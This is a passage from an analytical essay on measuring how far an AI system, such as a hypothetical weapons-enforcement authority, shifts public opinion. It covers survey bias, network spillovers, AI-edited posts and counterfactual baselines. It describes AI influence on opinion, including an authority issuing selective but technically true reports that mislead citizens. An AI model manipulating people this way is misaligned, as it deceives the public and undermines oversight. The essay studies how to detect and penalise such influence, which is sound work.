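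If people undercount when a list is longer, the error can run in the opposite direction. To test for this, the researchers repeated the experiment with Fidel Castro in Putin's place, assuming that Russians had no reason to hide their views of him. Castro's support was 60% when people were asked directly and 51% by the list method, a gap about as large as Putin's. The gap for Putin therefore probably came from the method and not from fear.

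When Frye and colleagues repeated the work in 2020 and 2021, the results were much harder to interpret. By then the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had survived a poisoning and gone to prison, so Russians had more reason to be careful.

| Politician | Survey | Support by direct question | Support by list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | January 2015 | 86% | 79–81% |
| Castro | March 2015 | 60% | 51% |
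| Putin | March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Leonid Brezhnev, former Soviet leader | June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Navalny | March 2021 | 22% | 23% |

Frye and colleagues doubt the naive reading that about a third of Putin's apparent supporters in March 2021 were pretending. It would imply that Russians were also pretending to like Castro and Brezhnev, yet felt free to tell a pollster that they supported Navalny.

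Frye and colleagues find it more plausible that people undercounted on the longer lists by more than in 2015, in which case Putin may have been about as popular as the polls suggested and Navalny a good deal more popular. Alternatively, the undercount may vary between politicians in some unknown way, and then these lists can't establish anyone's support. They don't know why the method performed worse, though they note that the pollster had switched from paper to tablets. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to mid-2022 and still found the picture ambiguous.

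The Castro test also depends on the researchers' judgement that nobody minds discussing Castro. Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, make a similar criticism of a related method, which compares people's answers to sensitive and non-sensitive questions. Researchers using it decide which questions are sensitive from their own knowledge of the field, without testing the choice.

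Even an unbiased list experiment would be too imprecise for most uses in a penalty. The January 2015 estimate of 81% had a 95% confidence interval from 70% to 91%, or roughly ten points either way. A penalty would be based on the change between two surveys, and their combined errors make that change uncertain by about 14 points either way. The designers could easily miss a ten-point shift in true approval. Reducing the uncertainty to two points would take about fifty times as many respondents, or roughly 80,000 per survey.

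An AI authority might also make the promise of anonymity harder to believe. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an online experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Some read a reminder that the government could obtain information about their online activity, others read an assurance that encryption would keep their answers confidential, and a control group read neither. The reminder reduced responses to sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points on average, and by 6.1 points among people who regularly used foreign media. The assurance had no detectable effect.

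Three points is a small effect, but it came from a few sentences of text in a country where people already knew about surveillance. The failure of the assurance matters more here, because it suggests designers could not restore candour just by promising confidentiality. A secret ballot run by a body independent of the authority would come closest to measuring private preferences as Kuran defines them, provided voters trusted its secrecy.

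### Which influences should count?

Even if the designers solve all these problems and establish that true approval of the weapons authority is 60%, compared with a baseline of 50%, they still won't know whether the authority did anything wrong. Frye and colleagues observed of Putin's supporters in 2015 that a sincere opinion can still be partly shaped by biased media.

The authority might have gained the ten points by preventing an attack, publishing a complete and accurate record of its work, publishing only the flattering parts, or threatening its critics. Threats can change what people privately think as well as what they say. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preferences were weak, so someone who keeps declaring her support out of caution may eventually mean it.

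A plain preference-shift penalty is the same in all four cases because it depends only on the size of the shift. This is hardest to defend when the authority has kept the peace. If the comparison society would have suffered an attack, the approval the authority gains by preventing it is by definition an induced shift, so the better the authority does its job, the larger its penalty. People usually think an institution deserves credit for good results, and elections are partly a way to give that credit.

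But citizens can't observe an attack that never happened, and they rely mainly on the authority to tell them how many plots it stopped. Suppose it closes 100 laboratories and finds weapons work in four. Its report could describe those four cases, leave out the other 96 closures, and contain no false statements. Readers would approve of the authority partly because it had stopped four weapons projects and partly because they didn't know about the other 96 closures.

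To separate the two, the designers would need to estimate what approval would have been if the authority had done the same work and reported it fully. If the estimate were 57%, they could accept seven of the ten points as earned and penalise the other three. Polls don't provide that figure, and the designers need a rule for which causes of a shift are acceptable before they can count only some of them. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several such rules.

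A natural rule is to accept changes that come from better information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers a version in which people discover their underlying preferences over time, so a change is legitimate if it brings them closer to what they already wanted. This rule would permit the complete record and probably the experience of peace. The paper objects that people also change through drift, deliberate choice or personal transformation, and that their new preferences are no better informed than the old ones in those cases. A woman who grows up under the authority and comes to care more about security than privacy may not have learned any fact that her parents didn't know. The selective report is also a problem for this rule, since its readers learn true things.

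Kanwal and Tran propose reflective endorsement, which judges the whole course of events by the preferences a person ends up with. It counts against the system if she would rather have had some readily available alternative. This protects someone who supported the authority out of fear and later resents it. But thorough indoctrination passes the test easily, because it leaves people glad that it happened. Judging by her initial preferences instead would rule out many changes that people value only afterwards, including many that come from education.

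Another approach is to ask people in advance how they are willing to be influenced. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation and stress people's preferences about how their own preferences change. A citizen might be content for the authority to change her mind with statistics but not with frightening films. Kanwal and Tran would turn such preferences into limits on what a system may do, including how far it may shift a person's preferences or beliefs. The advantage is that citizens rather than the designers set the standard. However, citizens will disagree, many will never have thought about how they want to be influenced, and an authority that can shape opinions can presumably shape these preferences too.

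The strictest proposal, from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences under consideration. These include the preferences a person held before the system influenced her, so her earlier preferences can rule out a policy that would indoctrinate her. Inaction always passes this test, and Kanwal and Tran object that in practice the criterion would often lead to inaction. For the weapons authority, inaction means leaving the ban unenforced.

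These proposals are mostly based on a person's preferences before or after the change. People ordinarily pay more attention to the method, and condemn a threat even if the victim later adopts the view it was meant to produce. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which concerns people whose moral judgements vary over time, also argues that designers need to understand how a preference changed before deciding whether an AI system should follow the new one. This is difficult because the same ten-point shift can come from several methods at once. A rule against deliberate influence would also be too broad since, as Kanwal and Tran point out, schools and public-health campaigns shape preferences on purpose.

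A rule about methods would clearly forbid threats and permit publishing a complete record. Selective emphasis is harder to classify, because it gives people true evidence to reason about. It would also be easy for an authority that controls the inspection files. In that case, though, the designers may not need to measure opinion, since an outside auditor with access to the files could check whether the authority had published all 100 closures.

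## What happens to the estimates when people influence one another?

Suppose the designers of the weapons authority have chosen a measure of public approval, and people answer honestly. The designers still have to estimate how much of that approval the authority caused. Estimating this one person at a time, as Carroll and colleagues did for recommender users, misses how the authority's effect on one citizen spreads to others.

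### The assumption behind individual estimates

Imagine that researchers could shield any citizen from the authority's influence, for instance by removing its reports and announcements from everything she reads. Write zᵢ = 1 if they shield person i and zᵢ = 0 if they don't, and let z₋ᵢ list what they do to everyone else. Her potential outcome, Yᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ), is the approval she would have under that arrangement. The no-spillover assumption, as Bhadra and Schweinberger state it in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), is that

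Yᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) = Yᵢ(zᵢ, z′₋ᵢ)

for every person i and any two lists z₋ᵢ and z′₋ᵢ. Her approval may depend on whether the researchers shield her, but not on whom else they shield.

If shielding one person doesn't affect anyone else, each person has two potential outcomes, one if shielded and one if not, and the difference between them is the effect on that person. Shielding a random half of a sample is then enough to estimate the average difference. If people do influence one another, each person in a population of N has 2^N potential outcomes, one for every way of choosing whom to shield. That makes 1,024 outcomes per person in a group of ten and more than a billion in a group of thirty, and only one of them happens. Statisticians call this problem interference. They can make progress only by assuming that most of these outcomes are equal or nearly so, for example because only close friends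 influence a person.

A person may influence a friend by forwarding the authority's report. Or she may read the report, come to approve of the inspections and make approval seem normal to her friend without mentioning the report. Bhadra and Schweinberger call this second kind of influence contagion. A single survey can't establish contagion, because if two friends both approve, either may have influenced the other, or they may share something the researchers didn't record, such as a childhood in a town that suffered an attack.

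*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) explains why recruiting people who don't know one another isn't enough to avoid the problem. If a trial takes one student from each school, no participant affects another, so the assumption holds within the sample. But classmates outside the trial still affect each participant. The trial gives a sound estimate of what happens when one student changes and her classmates don't, which may not be the effect researchers want to measure.

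### Local and global effects

The mental health of American teenagers has worsened since 2012, and one explanation blames the mass adoption of social media. Critics reply that when researchers randomly assign heavy users to quit for a few weeks, their mental health improves only slightly. Felton argues that these trials don't test the explanation, because they measure the effect of a local change and the explanation concerns a global one. With z = 1 for a person whom researchers encourage to quit, his definitions are:

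local effect = average over all i of [Yᵢ(1, everyone else 0) − Yᵢ(0, everyone else 0)]

global effect = average over all i of [Yᵢ(1, everyone else 1) − Yᵢ(0, everyone else 0)]

The two formulas differ only in their first term, in what happens to everyone else. Felton compares this with a badly ventilated building full of heavy smokers. A tenant who quits alone still breathes her neighbours' smoke, so she gains less than she would if the whole building quit. Similarly, a girl who leaves social media still sees the posts her friends show her, may pick up their anxieties, and may find that nobody wants to meet offline. News outlets may also have changed what they publish to suit what spreads well online, and she still reads that news.

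The trials also last weeks instead of years, and they measure the effect of quitting after years of use, when the question is about the effect of joining. Felton argues that small effects in individual trials are compatible with a large effect of mass adoption, so they are weak evidence against one. He doesn't claim that social media caused the decline, and none of this shows that it did.

For the weapons authority, let z = 1 again mean that researchers shield a citizen from its influence. Shielding everybody would produce the comparison society, so the global effect equals the induced shift that the designers want to penalise, apart from its sign. Shielding citizens one at a time measures only the local effect. Felton shows that the local and global effects can differ, but not by how much.

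### An AI system that edits what people say to one another

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the difference for AI tools that rewrite people's posts. The researchers gave nine language models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics and asked for improved posts that preserved the original meaning. They used text classifiers to score each version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Even among edits that stayed on the writer's side of the issue, the models tended to push in one direction. Google's Gemma 3, for example, moved posts on feminism towards "in favour" and posts on atheism towards "against".

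Each push was small. To see what many of them might do together, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. Everyone has an innate opinion, which never changes, and a current opinion, which she updates at each step:

new opinion = s × innate opinion + (1 − s) × average of her contacts' opinions, as the AI presents them

The weight s measures stubbornness. A person with s = 1 ignores everybody, and a person with s near 0 goes along with the average opinion of her contacts, which may give some contacts more weight than others. Without the AI, she would see each contact's true opinion x, but the AI's edits make her see f(x) instead.

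The simulations ran the model on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections, with f estimated from Gemma's actual edits. In the main comparison, 60% of users let the AI edit every post, and each run lasted 100 steps. The average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's bias, and it moved further when users were less stubborn. The long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias, which is how much the AI would change users' innate opinions if it edited them once and users didn't influence one another.

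That maximum should not be read as typical. For a simplified version, in which f is a straight line with slope m, everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, Tsirtsis and colleagues derive

long-run shift ÷ one-off bias = (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

Since m is below 1, this ratio is always less than (1 − s)/s. With s = 0.3, the average stubbornness in several of the paper's plots, the ratio stays below 2.4. A ratio of 8.9 would need people who give their own innate opinion a weight of about a tenth. The simulations use curved versions of f and an uneven network, so this limit doesn't strictly apply to them, but it suggests that the largest figure comes from a population that is very easily influenced.

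Nobody has measured these effects on a live platform, and Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large user study. They found that a platform can control the direction of the bias. When they tested the instructions behind a feature on X that explains posts, the AI system Grok supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones. Most of the difference came from a single guideline to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives". One line of instructions can affect every user at once, so an experiment that changes it for one user would again measure only a local effect.

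### What an individual experiment would find in such a society

The ratio of 8.9 compares a change in opinion with a change in text. A designer testing people one at a time would instead see the local effect on opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues don't calculate that effect, but it follows from their model. The example below applies their equation to invented numbers and makes a comparison that isn't in their paper.

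Suppose everyone is identical, with an innate opinion of 0.5 and a weight of 0.2 on it. The AI turns each opinion x into 0.9x + 0.07, so an opinion of 0.5 looks like 0.52 to others. The society settles where updating no longer changes anything:

x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.07), so x = 0.156 / 0.28 ≈ 0.557

Without the AI, everyone would have stayed at 0.5, so the induced shift is 0.057.

Now suppose researchers shield one citizen, who from then on reads her friends' posts unedited. Her friends still hold the opinion 0.557, because the AI still edits what they read. Her own opinion settles at

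0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.557 ≈ 0.546

which is only 0.011 lower than before. The experiment finds a fifth of the true shift, however many citizens the researchers shield in this way, as long as they are scattered thinly enough not to affect one another. A larger sample would only make the wrong figure more precise. If the designers based the penalty on it, the authority would pay for a fifth of the change it caused.

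The fraction is a fifth because the weight on innate opinion is 0.2. Shielding everyone removes the AI's edits from a citizen's feed and also changes what her friends think. In the model, she passes on a share (1 − s) of their change, so

global effect on her = local effect on her + (1 − s) × average global effect on her friends

When everyone is identical, the global effect is the same for her and her friends, and the equation becomes

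global effect = local effect / s

With s = 0.5 the global effect is twice the local one, and with s = 0.1 it is ten times the local one. The result doesn't depend on the shape of the AI's edits. It also holds for the population average when innate opinions differ, if everyone is equally stubborn and receives as much influence as they exert.

If everyone were equally stubborn, designers who knew s could multiply their individual estimates by 1/s. When stubbornness differs between people, the average value of s may not be enough. Suppose s is 0.1 for half the citizens and 0.5 for the other half, for an average of 0.3. If everyone listens to everyone equally, the global effect is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times the local one. If each half listens only to itself, the global effect is 6.1 times the local one. The designers would therefore need to know who listens to whom as well as how stubborn people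 are.

The estimate also depends on whether researchers introduce the AI to one citizen or shield her from it. If they gave one citizen the edited feed in a society otherwise without AI, her opinion would rise from 0.5 to 0.516, which is 28% of the global effect. Shielding her after the AI had spread would reveal only 20%. A pilot study before an authority takes office could therefore give a different estimate from the same study ten years later, even if neither the authority nor the citizens had changed.

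The calculation also assumes that people move smoothly towards the average of what they hear. But in Kuran's model, opposition can spread suddenly from nobody to everybody. Just before such a change, shielding one person would show no effect, so the designers could not infer the change's eventual size from it, and no fixed multiplier could correct the estimate.

### Votes that spread between friends

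*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) provides evidence that political influence spreads between real people. The researchers randomly assigned Facebook users to receive messages encouraging them to vote in the 2010 American congressional elections. They matched about six million users to public voting records, which let them compare recipients with non-recipients, and the friends of recipients with the friends of non-recipients.

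The message brought roughly 60,000 additional people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends, according to a summary by Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) in *Social influence and political mobilization*. Bond and colleagues found that nearly all of this spread occurred between close friends, who were more likely to know each other face to face. A comparison of only recipients and non-recipients would have found 60,000 of the 340,000 additional votes, or 18%.

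Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. Some users saw a banner with a reminder to vote, a link to polling places and the names of friends who had voted. Separately, some could see stories in their news feeds about friends who had voted. The two together raised turnout by an estimated 0.24 percentage points. Each additional close friend with a banner raised a person's own chance of voting by about 0.10 points, and people had about five close friends on average. That gives

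5 × 0.10 / 0.24 ≈ 2

extra voters among friends for each direct one, or roughly 180,000 votes in addition to 90,000.

The vote totals make the multiplier look more certain than it is. The 95% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from 0.03 to 0.44 points. Dividing the same 0.5 points by the ends of that interval gives between about one and about seventeen extra voters for each one gained directly. In 2010 the ratio was nearly five. The size of the friends' effect is also uncertain, although Jones and colleagues found that the effect was very unlikely to be due to chance.

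Facebook showed the banner to 98% of users in 2012, so the experiment resembled shielding a few people in a society that a message had already reached. By chance, some people had a close friend without the banner, which let the researchers estimate how much its effect spread between friends. But for someone with five close friends, the probability that all five lacked it was about three in a billion, so there was almost certainly nobody like that among the 15 million people they analysed. To estimate what would have happened if nobody had seen the banner, they had to assume that five friends have five times the effect of one.

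Turnout is also easier to spread than approval. Most people agree that voting is good, and it is easy to follow the example of a friend who says she has voted. If she says she approves of laboratory inspections, she may start an argument. Still, these unusually large experiments show that most of a message's political effect can occur among people whom a direct comparison would count as unaffected.

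### When spillovers weaken influence

The long-run shift can be smaller than the one-off bias even when people influence one another. In the model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, raising the weight on innate opinion from 0.2 to 0.6 in the worked example reduces the long-run shift to 0.0125, below the one-off bias of 0.02, because stubborn people absorb only part of what they read. An experiment that shielded one of them would still underestimate the global effect, since people in this model can only move towards their friends. A local experiment can overstate the global effect only if people compete or react against one another.

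Competition is the clearest case. *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (Peng, Ye and Zheng, 2025) mentions online marketplaces, where one buyer's purchase leaves less stock for the next. Suppose a site has ten concert tickets and starts recommending them to half its visitors. Those visitors buy most of the tickets, so the recommendation seems to work very well, but the site would still sell only ten if it recommended them to everybody.

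Messages can compete for limited attention, even though opinions aren't scarce in the way tickets are. In the 2012 Facebook experiment, the feed stories about friends who had voted had almost no effect on the close friends of the people assigned to see them. Jones and colleagues suggest that such stories may get lost among the other election content in a feed. Similarly, a striking announcement from the weapons authority might impress one citizen whose feed contains no others, but make little impression if every feed is full of them.

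A sceptical companion can reduce influence as well. Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, ran text conversations in which one AI agent tried to persuade a human participant while a second AI agent listened. The human's attitude changed more when the listening agent accepted the argument and less when it remained unconvinced. Because the listener was a program and the conversation was artificial, the result is weak evidence for the size of such effects among friends, but it shows that the same exchange can either spread an opinion or limit its spread.

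People may also respond to a message by talking less. In *Experimenting with Networks* (2025), Chandrasekhar and Jackson describe research in which people who had received some initial information became less likely to discuss the subject with a neighbour. Perhaps they had less to gain from asking, in which case they should have ended up knowing at least as much as before. Or perhaps they feared that asking would make them look slow, and so may have ended up knowing less. An authority that informs every citizen directly could therefore reduce the conversations that would otherwise have spread its message.

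An AI system can also replace influence that people would have encountered anyway. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found frontier AI more persuasive than the expert humans in its tests, but it cautions that adding up the effects of individual conversations doesn't give the net effect on society. The net effect depends on what the conversations replace. If a citizen asks the authority's chatbot about inspections instead of an equally enthusiastic relative, the chatbot may change her mind to a view she would have reached anyway.

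Institutions respond to large changes too. Felton notes that widespread use of social media can lead companies to remove harmful content, or create demand for apps that limit screen time. A weapons authority that gains a few supporters in an experiment will probably go unnoticed, but if it gains millions, newspapers and rival parties may campaign against it. Whether such responses outweigh imitation between friends will depend on the issue. Estimates based on individuals could therefore be too high or too low, so the designers can't safely adjust them all in the same direction.

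### Randomising whole groups

If most influence passes between people in the same town, researchers can run a cluster-randomised experiment, shielding whole towns instead of single citizens. In a shielded town, a citizen's friends change along with her, so comparing towns captures the influence that individual experiments miss.

How much it captures depends on where people's influences come from. Return to the invented society in which everyone puts a weight of 0.2 on her innate opinion. Let q be the share of social influence that comes from inside the shielded group, and suppose opinion elsewhere stays at 0.557. Then

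fall in opinion in the shielded group = local effect / (1 − (1 − s)q)

| Share of influence from inside the group | Fall in opinion | Share of the global effect found |
|---|---|---|
| None (one person alone) | 0.011 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.019 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.041 | 71% |
| 99% | 0.055 | 96% |
| 100% | 0.057 | 100% |

Even if nine-tenths of the influence on a town's residents comes from other residents, an experiment that shields the town misses more than a quarter of the effect. If half the influence comes from national news and distant contacts, the experiment detects only a third of the effect. The experiment misses part of the effect because even a small outside influence acts on everyone in town, and the residents then pass it on to one another.

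Larger groups reduce the error from spillovers but leave fewer groups to compare. Thirty towns of 10,000 have 300,000 residents in total, but if opinion within each town moves together, they provide closer to thirty independent observations. Peng and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the entire population is one group. Treating everybody or nobody then removes the spillover error but leaves a random error about as large as the effect itself.

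Peng and colleagues' method is designed to work with smaller groups. When it estimates the effect of treating one person, it also counts changes among her immediate neighbours in the network. This removes most of the error from spillovers when they are modest and combine smoothly, and it produces much less random error than methods designed to remove all of the spillover error. Peng and colleagues report that it performed better than the usual alternatives in tests on a large social network and a ride-sharing simulator.

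But the method assumes that a person's outcome depends only on what happens to her and her neighbours, and political opinions spread further than that. In the worked example, shielding a citizen and all her friends lowers her opinion by about 0.021, or 36% of the global effect, if we ignore influence that returns to her indirectly. To reach 90% of the global effect, the researchers would have to shield everyone within ten steps of her, which in most countries would probably mean almost everyone.

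Group experiments also face practical difficulties. Felton cites a recent cluster-randomised trial on social media as suggestive evidence that effects per person are larger when groups quit together, but only about a third of the other group members in that trial deactivated their accounts as asked. Shielding a town from an AI authority could be even harder, because residents travel, watch television and talk to relatives elsewhere.

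### Modelling the network

Instead of isolating groups, researchers can try to model how influence spreads. Chandrasekhar and Jackson work through an example in which a person's behaviour depends on her own treatment and on what her contacts do. The model has two unknowns, the strength of the treatment and the strength of influence between contacts. If these are the same for everybody, and the treatment people receive varies enough, researchers may be able to estimate both from a single network. They can then predict what would happen if everyone received the treatment, without needing thousands of separate societies.

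That saving depends on the model being nearly right. Peng and colleagues point out that such methods offer no guarantee when the model is wrong. In the worked example, the true global effect is 0.057. If an individual experiment finds a local effect of 0.011, a weight on innate opinion of 0.25 implies a global effect of 0.046, while a weight of 0.15 implies 0.076. Opinion surveys don't measure this weight directly, and it may differ between weapons inspections and taxes.

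The researchers also need to know who influences whom. Chandrasekhar and Jackson consider it generally impossible to capture the whole relevant network in the field. People may borrow money from one household, get news from another, and hear about a job from a cousin or a casual acquaintance. A survey that asks for "friends" mixes some of these relationships and misses others. Online records are more detailed but omit conversations at work or at dinner. The treatment can also change the network, as when two friends stop discussing politics because one has come to approve of the authority and the other hasn't.

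More data can help with some of these problems. Researchers can ask whom people share meals with or borrow from, survey them repeatedly, and use partial records to estimate missing connections. Before choosing a model, they can also test for spillovers by checking whether people's opinions vary with what happened to their friends. This test is most informative when the network has many parts that hardly affect one another.

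A national authority may leave few such parts. If information given to any citizen quickly reaches all the others, either everyone is effectively exposed or no one is, and Chandrasekhar and Jackson conclude that researchers can't learn the effect from that network however many people it contains. The results of the weapons ban also appear in the national news. Shielding a town from the authority's announcements doesn't shield it from newspapers that report them, or from politicians who respond to them in speeches.

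Treating the newspaper as one more contact in the network doesn't solve this, because every reader receives the same change at the same time, leaving no unexposed group for comparison. Suppose in one month the authority rewrites its announcements and also stops an attack, and approval rises by six points. Surveying another million citizens would measure the rise more precisely, but it would not show how much of it came from the announcements. Regional rollouts and simulated societies are attempts to supply the missing comparison.

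## What can stand in for a society without the AI?

To score the weapons authority, the designers need two figures for every year it operates:

induced shift = opinion in the actual society − opinion in the comparison society

A survey can measure preferences in the society with the AI, but nobody can survey the comparison society without it. The designers have to estimate that society's preferences, and any error in the estimate becomes an error in the penalty.

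### What a single history leaves out

Carroll and colleagues' network could learn from thousands of separate users, but a country has only one history. Forty years of monthly surveys would give 480 readings, but they would all come from that one history, in which the authority is founded only once.

The country has also lived under only one version of the authority, which says little about its decisions. If the designers want to train a version that goes on television to explain every closure, they must predict how citizens would react in order to score it, and the existing record contains little evidence about that.

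There is also no political counterpart to the random feed that served as the baseline for recommenders. A weapons authority that acted at random would presumably choose which laboratories to close by lottery. No legislature would pay for such an authority, and even if one did, the authority would itself change public opinion, mostly for the worse.

### Forecasts from the society's own past

The easiest substitute to obtain is the country's own record from before the authority took office. The designers fit a trend to old surveys, extend it, and treat any gap between the forecast and later surveys as the induced shift. This assumes that whatever moved opinion in the past keeps moving it in the same way.

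Even if it does, the forecast soon becomes too vague. If opinion drifts unpredictably, with independent yearly changes that have a standard deviation of two points, the 95% range is about eight points either way after four years and sixteen after sixteen years. Two points a year is not much. Without any AI authority involved, Vladimir Putin's reported support fell by 25 points between March 2015 and November 2020.

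The moment at which an intervention begins can also mislead. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Public Opinion Projection for Intervention Decision-Making*, study how online opinion in China responds to official announcements. They illustrate the problem with a simple equation:

fall in attention to an event = α × b + β × a

Here b measures how far interest would have died down anyway, and α converts it into a fall in attention. The term a is 1 if officials make an announcement and 0 if they don't, and β is the effect of the announcement. If researchers take the average fall for events with an announcement and subtract the average for events without one, they get

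β + α × (difference in average b)

Officials tend to speak when attention is near its peak and about to fall. The events they address therefore have a larger b, which makes the announcement appear to cause a decline that would have happened anyway.

A legislature would probably create a weapons authority at a similar moment, soon after an attack. Suppose support for inspections is 80% on the day the authority is founded and falls to 72% over the next two years as the memory of the attack fades. Without the authority, it would have fallen to 65%. A designer who uses the founding day as the baseline would measure an eight-point fall, even though the authority raised support by seven points.

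Ren and colleagues try to correct for this with records of events on the social network Weibo. They train a neural network to describe each event in a way that reveals as little as possible about how officials responded, which makes events with different responses more comparable. This slightly reduced their measure of the leftover information, from 0.163 to 0.140. They can check a forecast against what happened, but no record shows what would have followed an announcement that officials never made. They therefore relied mainly on partly artificial data, where they knew the answer, to test whether their method finds true causes.

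The method also needs many events with varied official responses. A weapons authority makes many announcements, so the designers could perhaps estimate the effect of adding or removing one. But the authority would exist in both cases, so the comparison would not measure the effects of its existence.

### Places that adopt later

Cable television provided an unusually good comparison of this kind. Fox News, a conservative channel, launched in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies in about a fifth of American towns had added it. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared voting in 9,256 towns. Once they took account of a town's population and its cable system, whether it had the channel seemed to depend little on its politics. They could therefore use the towns without Fox News to estimate what would have happened in the others:

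effect = change in towns with Fox News − change in towns without it

Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got the channel than in towns that didn't. The researchers could detect such a small effect only because they had data on thousands of towns.

If the weapons authority began work in some regions before others, its designers could do the same calculation. They would then have to accept what the subtraction removes:

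change in early regions = natural shift + common effect + local effect

change in other regions = natural shift + common effect

difference = local effect

The common effect is the change in opinion that the authority causes in every region at once. Suppose support for inspections rises by nine points in the early regions and by six in the others. Two of those six points would have come anyway, and the other four come from national news about the authority, which reaches people whether or not it inspects anything near them. The true induced shift is seven points in the early regions and four in the others, but the comparison gives three and zero.

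The same limit applies to the Fox News estimate. If the channel changed what other networks covered or what candidates promised, those changes also reached towns without it, and the estimate leaves them out. DellaVigna and Kaplan wanted to know what happens when a town gets the channel, so the omission matters little for their study. But a penalty is supposed to cover everything the authority causes, and for a national institution the effect shared by all towns may well be the larger part.

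The comparison also stops working once the last region joins, because no region is left without the authority. Comparing the newest region with regions that joined earlier works only if opinion in the earlier regions has settled. Suppose the authority raises support by two points a year wherever it operates, and the north has had it for five years when the south joins. In the south's first year, support rises by two points in both regions, so the difference between the increases is zero and the authority appears to have had no influence.

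If the designers left one region out for good, anyone who wanted to build a biological weapon would know to go there. The designers would also have to choose the region by lottery, since a region that volunteers to go without inspectors probably distrusts them already. They could instead inspect that region like all the others and withhold only the authority's announcements, but this would test only the effect of the announcements, and only if the region's newspapers didn't report them.

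### A weighted mix of other places

Often just one place adopts a policy, and no other place is similar enough to serve as a comparison. California was in this position in 1989, when it raised its cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and began a large campaign against smoking. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, compared California with the weighted average of other states that best matched it before the law, including its cigarette sales since 1970. The best mix was about 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut.

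This "synthetic California" tracked the real one closely until 1988, then diverged. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person per year than the mix predicted. To see whether such a gap could arise by chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the 38 other states, as if that state had passed the law. None had a gap as large as California's relative to how closely its mix had fit before the law. If one of the 39 states had been chosen at random to pass the law, the chance of choosing the one with the largest relative gap would be 1 in 39, or 2.6%.

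For a national weapons authority, the ingredients would be other countries. Several things that went well for California would go less well here:

- Tax records count packs of cigarettes in the same way in every state. Approval of unannounced inspections means something different in a country where the police already search homes without a warrant.
- A weighted average can't be higher than its highest ingredient. If the country that adopts the authority has the most trusting citizens in the world, every mix of other countries will fall short of it.
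- With nine suitable countries instead of 38 states, even a perfect result in the chance test would have a probability of 1 in 10.

The states that make up synthetic California must also be unaffected by the policy. Abadie and colleagues excluded states that had introduced large tobacco programmes or tax rises of their own. If Californians had driven to Nevada for cheap cigarettes and raised sales there by ten packs per resident, synthetic California's sales would have been 2.3 packs per resident too high, and the study would have overstated the law's effect by the same amount.

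With opinion, the error would more likely run the other way. If people in the comparison countries read about the authority and come to approve of inspections themselves, the mix moves in the same direction as the country under study. When a fraction k of the effect reaches the comparison countries,

estimated shift = (1 − k) × true shift

With k = 0.4, the designers would measure a ten-point shift as six points. A ban on biological weapons makes most sense if it covers the whole world, but that leaves no countries for comparison. Ren and colleagues cite an application of the method to Community Notes, the system X uses to attach corrections to posts. A platform has many posts without notes to use as comparisons, but the designers of a worldwide authority would have only the world's own past, interruptions of the authority's work, and models.

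### Switching the system off

The designers could silence the authority for a few weeks and see whether opinion moves back. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a directly relevant experiment from the summer of 2023. At the time, X let people choose between a chronological feed, which lists new posts from the accounts they follow, and an algorithmic feed, which reorders those posts and adds others. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The results cover the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

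About a quarter of these people had been using the chronological feed. The experiment switched the algorithm on for half of them and off for half of the rest. The figures below are percentage-point differences from people who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
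| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The test of switching off had more users (3,759, compared with 1,206 for switching on), so a lack of data doesn't explain the difference. The reported p-value implies that switching off is unlikely to have moved people back by more than about 0.03 standard deviations.

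Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who never switched it on. Long-time users who lost the algorithm kept following the same accounts, so part of its influence stayed in their feeds.

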